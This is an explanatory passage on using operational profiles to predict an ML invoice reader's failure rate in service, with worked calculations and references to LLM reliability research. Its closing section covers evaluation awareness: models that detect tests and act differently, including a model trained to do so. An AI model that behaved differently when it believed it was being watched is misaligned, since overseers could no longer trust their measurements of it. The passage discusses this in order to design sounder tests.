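The factorial experiment measured four failure rates for the invoice reader: 2% with neither condition, 4% with only a second amount, 6% with only a noisy scan, and 8% with both. To predict how many wrong payments the reader will cause, the company also needs to know how often each kind of invoice arrives. In *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, Musa (1993) uses the term "operational profile" for a numerical description of how people will use a system.

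### Building the profile

An engineer can build a profile by dividing use into smaller and smaller parts. They list the groups of users, the system's operating modes, the functions it performs in each mode, and how often each function occurs under each combination of conditions. The invoice reader might serve a head office that receives most invoices by email and a warehouse that scans paper ones. Its modes might be ordinary days and the rush at the end of the month. Its only function is to read the amount payable.

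Briand (2010), in lecture slides on the method, gives the usual number of operations as 20 to several hundred and lists field data, simulation and estimates as sources for their frequencies. An entry can include conditions as well as the operation. In an example from Musa (1999), one entry for a phone system is an answered voice call for a subscriber without a pager, which occurs with probability 0.18.

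For the invoice reader, clerks could label a random sample of 500 recent invoices. Suppose they find that 35 have only a second amount, 10 have only a noisy scan, 5 have both and 450 have neither. The sample has to be random because a log of reviewed invoices would distort the mix of conditions, just as it would distort failure rates.

### The weighted failure rate

If $f_c$ is the share of invoices with combination $c$ and $p_c$ is the failure rate for that combination, the overall failure rate is

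$$p_{\text{use}} = \sum_c f_c\,p_c$$

The table applies this to the sample and to the mix after a change of suppliers (illustrative figures):

| Invoices | Failure rate | Share before the change | Share after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither condition | 2% | 90% | 60% |
| Second amount only | 4% | 7% | 20% |
| Noisy scan only | 6% | 2% | 10% |
| Both | 8% | 1% | 10% |
| **Overall failure rate** | | **2.28%** | **3.4%** |

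The component hasn't changed, but at 20,000 invoices a month, wrong payments rise from 456 to 680. The engineer can calculate the new rate without more tests. Wohlin's *Re-Certification of Software Reliability without Re-Testing* describes a method for the same problem in ordinary software. The calculation is valid only if the four failure rates still hold, and they may not if the new suppliers' bad scans are worse than the old suppliers'.

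An analyst who multiplied the two conditions' separate multipliers would use an error rate of 12% instead of 8% for invoices with both conditions. This would overstate the overall error rate by about 2% before the change (2.32% instead of 2.28%) and by about 12% after it (3.8% instead of 3.4%). An untested interaction therefore has little effect on the overall rate while the two conditions rarely occur together.

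The company can also use the profile to decide what to fix first. Noise has the larger multiplier, but before the change it adds 0.12 percentage points to the overall rate (four points on 3% of invoices), while the second amount adds 0.16 (two points on 8%). Zhao (2026) makes the same argument in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, using an old study of IBM software in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, a tenth as many as removing one fault that causes a failure every five years.

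### Uncertainty in the frequencies and the rates

Both parts of the sum are estimates. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, combine their uncertainties with

$$\operatorname{Var}(p_{\text{use}}) = \sum_c \left[\bar p_c^{\,2}\operatorname{Var}(f_c) + \bar f_c^{\,2}\operatorname{Var}(p_c) + \operatorname{Var}(f_c)\operatorname{Var}(p_c)\right]$$

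where the bars mark the estimated values. The formula treats all the frequencies and rates as independent. Frequencies can't be independent of one another, because they add up to 1 and an overestimate of one forces an underestimate elsewhere. The engineer can avoid this problem by simulation, drawing a set of frequencies that adds up to 1 and a value for each failure rate, calculating the overall rate, and repeating this thousands of times.

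With 5,000 test runs per combination and 500 labelled invoices, the overall error rate before the change is 2.28%, plus or minus 0.36 points. The independence formula gives a margin of 0.38 points, so its error is small here. Knowing the frequencies exactly would only reduce the margin to 0.35 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 2% error rate, which applies to 90% of invoices.

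Sometimes there is no sample to label, for example before a company signs up a new group of suppliers. Zhao suggests using a range of plausible profiles. If between 5% and 30% of the invoices will have a second amount and between 1% and 20% will be noisy, the overall failure rate will be between 2.14% and 3.4%. This calculation needs only the total share of invoices with each condition, because the effects of the two conditions add. If the conditions interacted on the difference scale, the engineer would also need a range for how often they occur together.

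### Dividing the test runs

Musa recommends allocating tests according to use, so that if a deadline ends testing early, the most common operations have had the most tests. The table compares three ways to divide 20,000 runs. The margins are for a 95% interval, with the frequencies taken as known.

| Division of runs | Neither / second amount / noise / both | Margin before the change | Margin after it |
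|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5,000 / 5,000 / 5,000 / 5,000 | 0.35 points | 0.28 points |
| In proportion to use | 18,000 / 1,400 / 400 / 200 | 0.21 points | 0.50 points |
| Most precise for the old mix | 17,122 / 1,864 / 645 / 369 | 0.20 points | 0.40 points |

In the last row, the number of runs is proportional to $f_c\sqrt{p_c(1-p_c)}$, which gives more runs to combinations with more variable results. This barely improves on allocation by use. Both work well for the old mix but badly for the new one, because they include few of the invoices that later became common. Equal groups are better when the mix may change, and they also give more precise estimates of the multipliers.

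How tests are divided among conditions can decide whether a component passes. As an example of a reliability claim, Zhao proposes accepting a customer-support assistant only if the upper 95% limit on its rate of serious failures is below 2.5%. If the company applied that threshold to wrong payments under the old mix, the component would fail after equal testing, with an upper limit of 2.58%, and pass after testing in proportion to use, with an upper limit of 2.47%. Both limits include the uncertainty in the frequencies.

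### Combinations that nobody has tested

Some invoices will have a combination of conditions that the engineer never tested. Zhao and colleagues suggest testing the most common combinations until they cover, say, 99% of use, and assuming the worst for the rest. If invoices with tested combinations fail at 2.28%, the overall rate could be anywhere from 2.26%, if the other 1% never fail, to 3.26%, if they always fail. The untested 1% therefore adds more uncertainty than the experiment's sampling error.

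The engineer can use the labelled sample to estimate roughly what share of future invoices will have a combination of conditions that the sample didn't contain. The Good–Turing method estimates this share as the number of combinations that appeared exactly once, divided by the sample size. If five of the 500 invoices each had a unique combination, such as a torn page with French labels, about 1% of future invoices will have a combination that wasn't in the sample. If the software can detect these invoices, sending them to a clerk keeps them from adding to the model's failure rate.

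### Failures that cost more

A failure rate gives an error of one cent the same weight as an error of a thousand euros. To predict losses, the engineer can replace each failure rate with the average loss per invoice. Suppose each error added by the second amount means paying last month's balance again, which costs €500, and any other error costs €20. The average loss per invoice is €1.22 before the change of suppliers and €3.56 after it. The failure rate rises by half, but the loss nearly triples. Before the change, repeated balances make up 7% of wrong payments but 65% of the loss.

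Average loss can hide rare disasters, so Zhao recommends keeping the severity categories visible. The company might set one limit on the average loss and another on the rate of errors that cost more than €10,000.

### Profiles for images and language

The invoice profile has four entries because the engineer chose two conditions. Zhao and colleagues tried to define a profile over the inputs themselves. They divided all possible inputs into cells small enough that all inputs in a cell share one correct label, estimated how often inputs fall in each cell, and tested the classifier on random points in each one. For a simple problem with two input variables, this took a grid of 250 by 250, or 62,500 cells. With eight variables and 250 divisions of each, the grid would have about 15 billion billion cells.

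Images have far more than eight variables, so the researchers compressed each image in two sets of small images, to 8 numbers in one set and 16 in the other, and tested only the most common cells. On CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs, they estimated a failure rate of 23.4%, whereas the classifier misclassified 8.5% of the ordinary test images. The larger figure includes errors on slightly altered photographs, which real users may rarely send. The method assumes every small variation within a cell is equally likely.

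Zhao and colleagues also take the classifier's majority answer as the correct one in cells without data, so a cell where the classifier is always wrong is counted as error-free. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. It may help to explain why their estimates for the three simple problems are lower than the ordinary test errors. The gap is tenfold for the problem with sparse data (0.83% against 8.0%) but only 1.5-fold for the one with dense data. The published upper limits also look too low, because they match a calculation that adds 1.96 times the variance instead of 1.96 times its square root.

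A short list of conditions keeps the number of cells manageable, but each failure rate then averages over everything the list leaves out. Zhao cites a study in which changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning shifted an older model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. To predict failures in use, an engineer must know how often users write in each format. For noisy scans, the engineer must also know how often each level of speckle occurs, because the 6% rate was measured at one fixed amount.

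*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies profiles to language models. It combines partial pooling with a range of priors, weights the results by use, and defines reliability as the probability that the next $n$ tasks all succeed. If the invoice reader's failures were independent, its probability of reading 100 invoices in a row correctly would be about 10% before the change of suppliers and 3% after it.

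They also varied the mix of two reading tests, BoolQ and the harder RACE-H. The failure rates below follow from their published accuracies:

| Share of RACE-H questions | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.7% | 10.6% |
| 52% | 27.6% | 13.1% |
| 90% | 41.2% | 15.4% |

The two models are nearly equal for one user and far apart for another. GPT-4o's 55% accuracy on RACE-H needs checking, because the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 82% and the paper's discussion ranks GPT-4o above it. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues based their main profile on the sizes of the test sets, a method they don't recommend for real deployments. Neither their paper nor Zhao's 2026 research agenda has deployment data, so neither shows how well a measured profile predicts failures in use.

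### Whether behaviour under test matches behaviour in use

The weighted sum also assumes that the component fails as often in service as it did under test. This could be wrong if a model can distinguish a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that testing could then understate or overstate the failure rate. A model might behave well because someone is testing it, or badly because its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

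Several studies have found that models' internal activations differ between test and deployment inputs. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found that a simple classifier could use these activations to tell the two apart. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) obtained a similar result with 100 real conversations and 100 questions from a test called MASK. The conversations and questions probably also differ in topic and style, so a classifier could separate them even if the model had no representation of being tested.

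Telling a model that it is deployed doesn't ensure that it will rule out being evaluated. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models given instructions that described a real deployment still put the probability that they were being evaluated at 15% to 55%.

Recognising a test need not change the failure rate. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they say they are being tested. The paper also cites a model that researchers trained to behave differently when it recognised a test, which shows that recognition can change behaviour.

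Developers can compare how often a model mentions being tested in evaluations and in real traffic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) did this for the language model Beam and found similar rates, except in a test of jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's restrictions). The comparison can expose an unrealistic test, but similar rates are only weak evidence that a test is realistic, because a model may notice a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, more than 93.9% of the answers contained no sign that the model had noticed the test, even though its activations separated test inputs from deployment inputs.

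A model reading invoices has little reason to behave strategically, so if it fails more often in service than in the test, the cause is more likely to be a difference in image resizing, time limits or retries. Replaying logged invoices helps with both problems. If the stored input and the configuration are identical to those in service, the model has no information that would distinguish the test from real use. An AI agent is harder to replay this way, because the date or the surrounding files may reveal the test.

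The engineer should also compare the prediction with results from the live service. Suppose clerks check 2,000 random invoices that the model has read. At the predicted rate of 2.28%, they should find about 46 wrong amounts, and any number between 31 and 61 would be consistent with the prediction. If they find 80, the engineer can first recalculate the prediction using the mix of conditions in those 2,000 invoices. If that doesn't explain the excess, the engineer can replay the invoices in the test set-up. If the failures recur there, the list of conditions probably missed something about the invoices. If most of them disappear, the cause is probably in the live software.

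The company can detect a change in the mix of invoices much sooner than a change in the failure rate. In a monthly sample of 500, the change of suppliers would raise the expected number of invoices with a second amount from 40 to 150. It would raise the expected number of wrong readings only from 11 to 17, a difference that could easily be chance.
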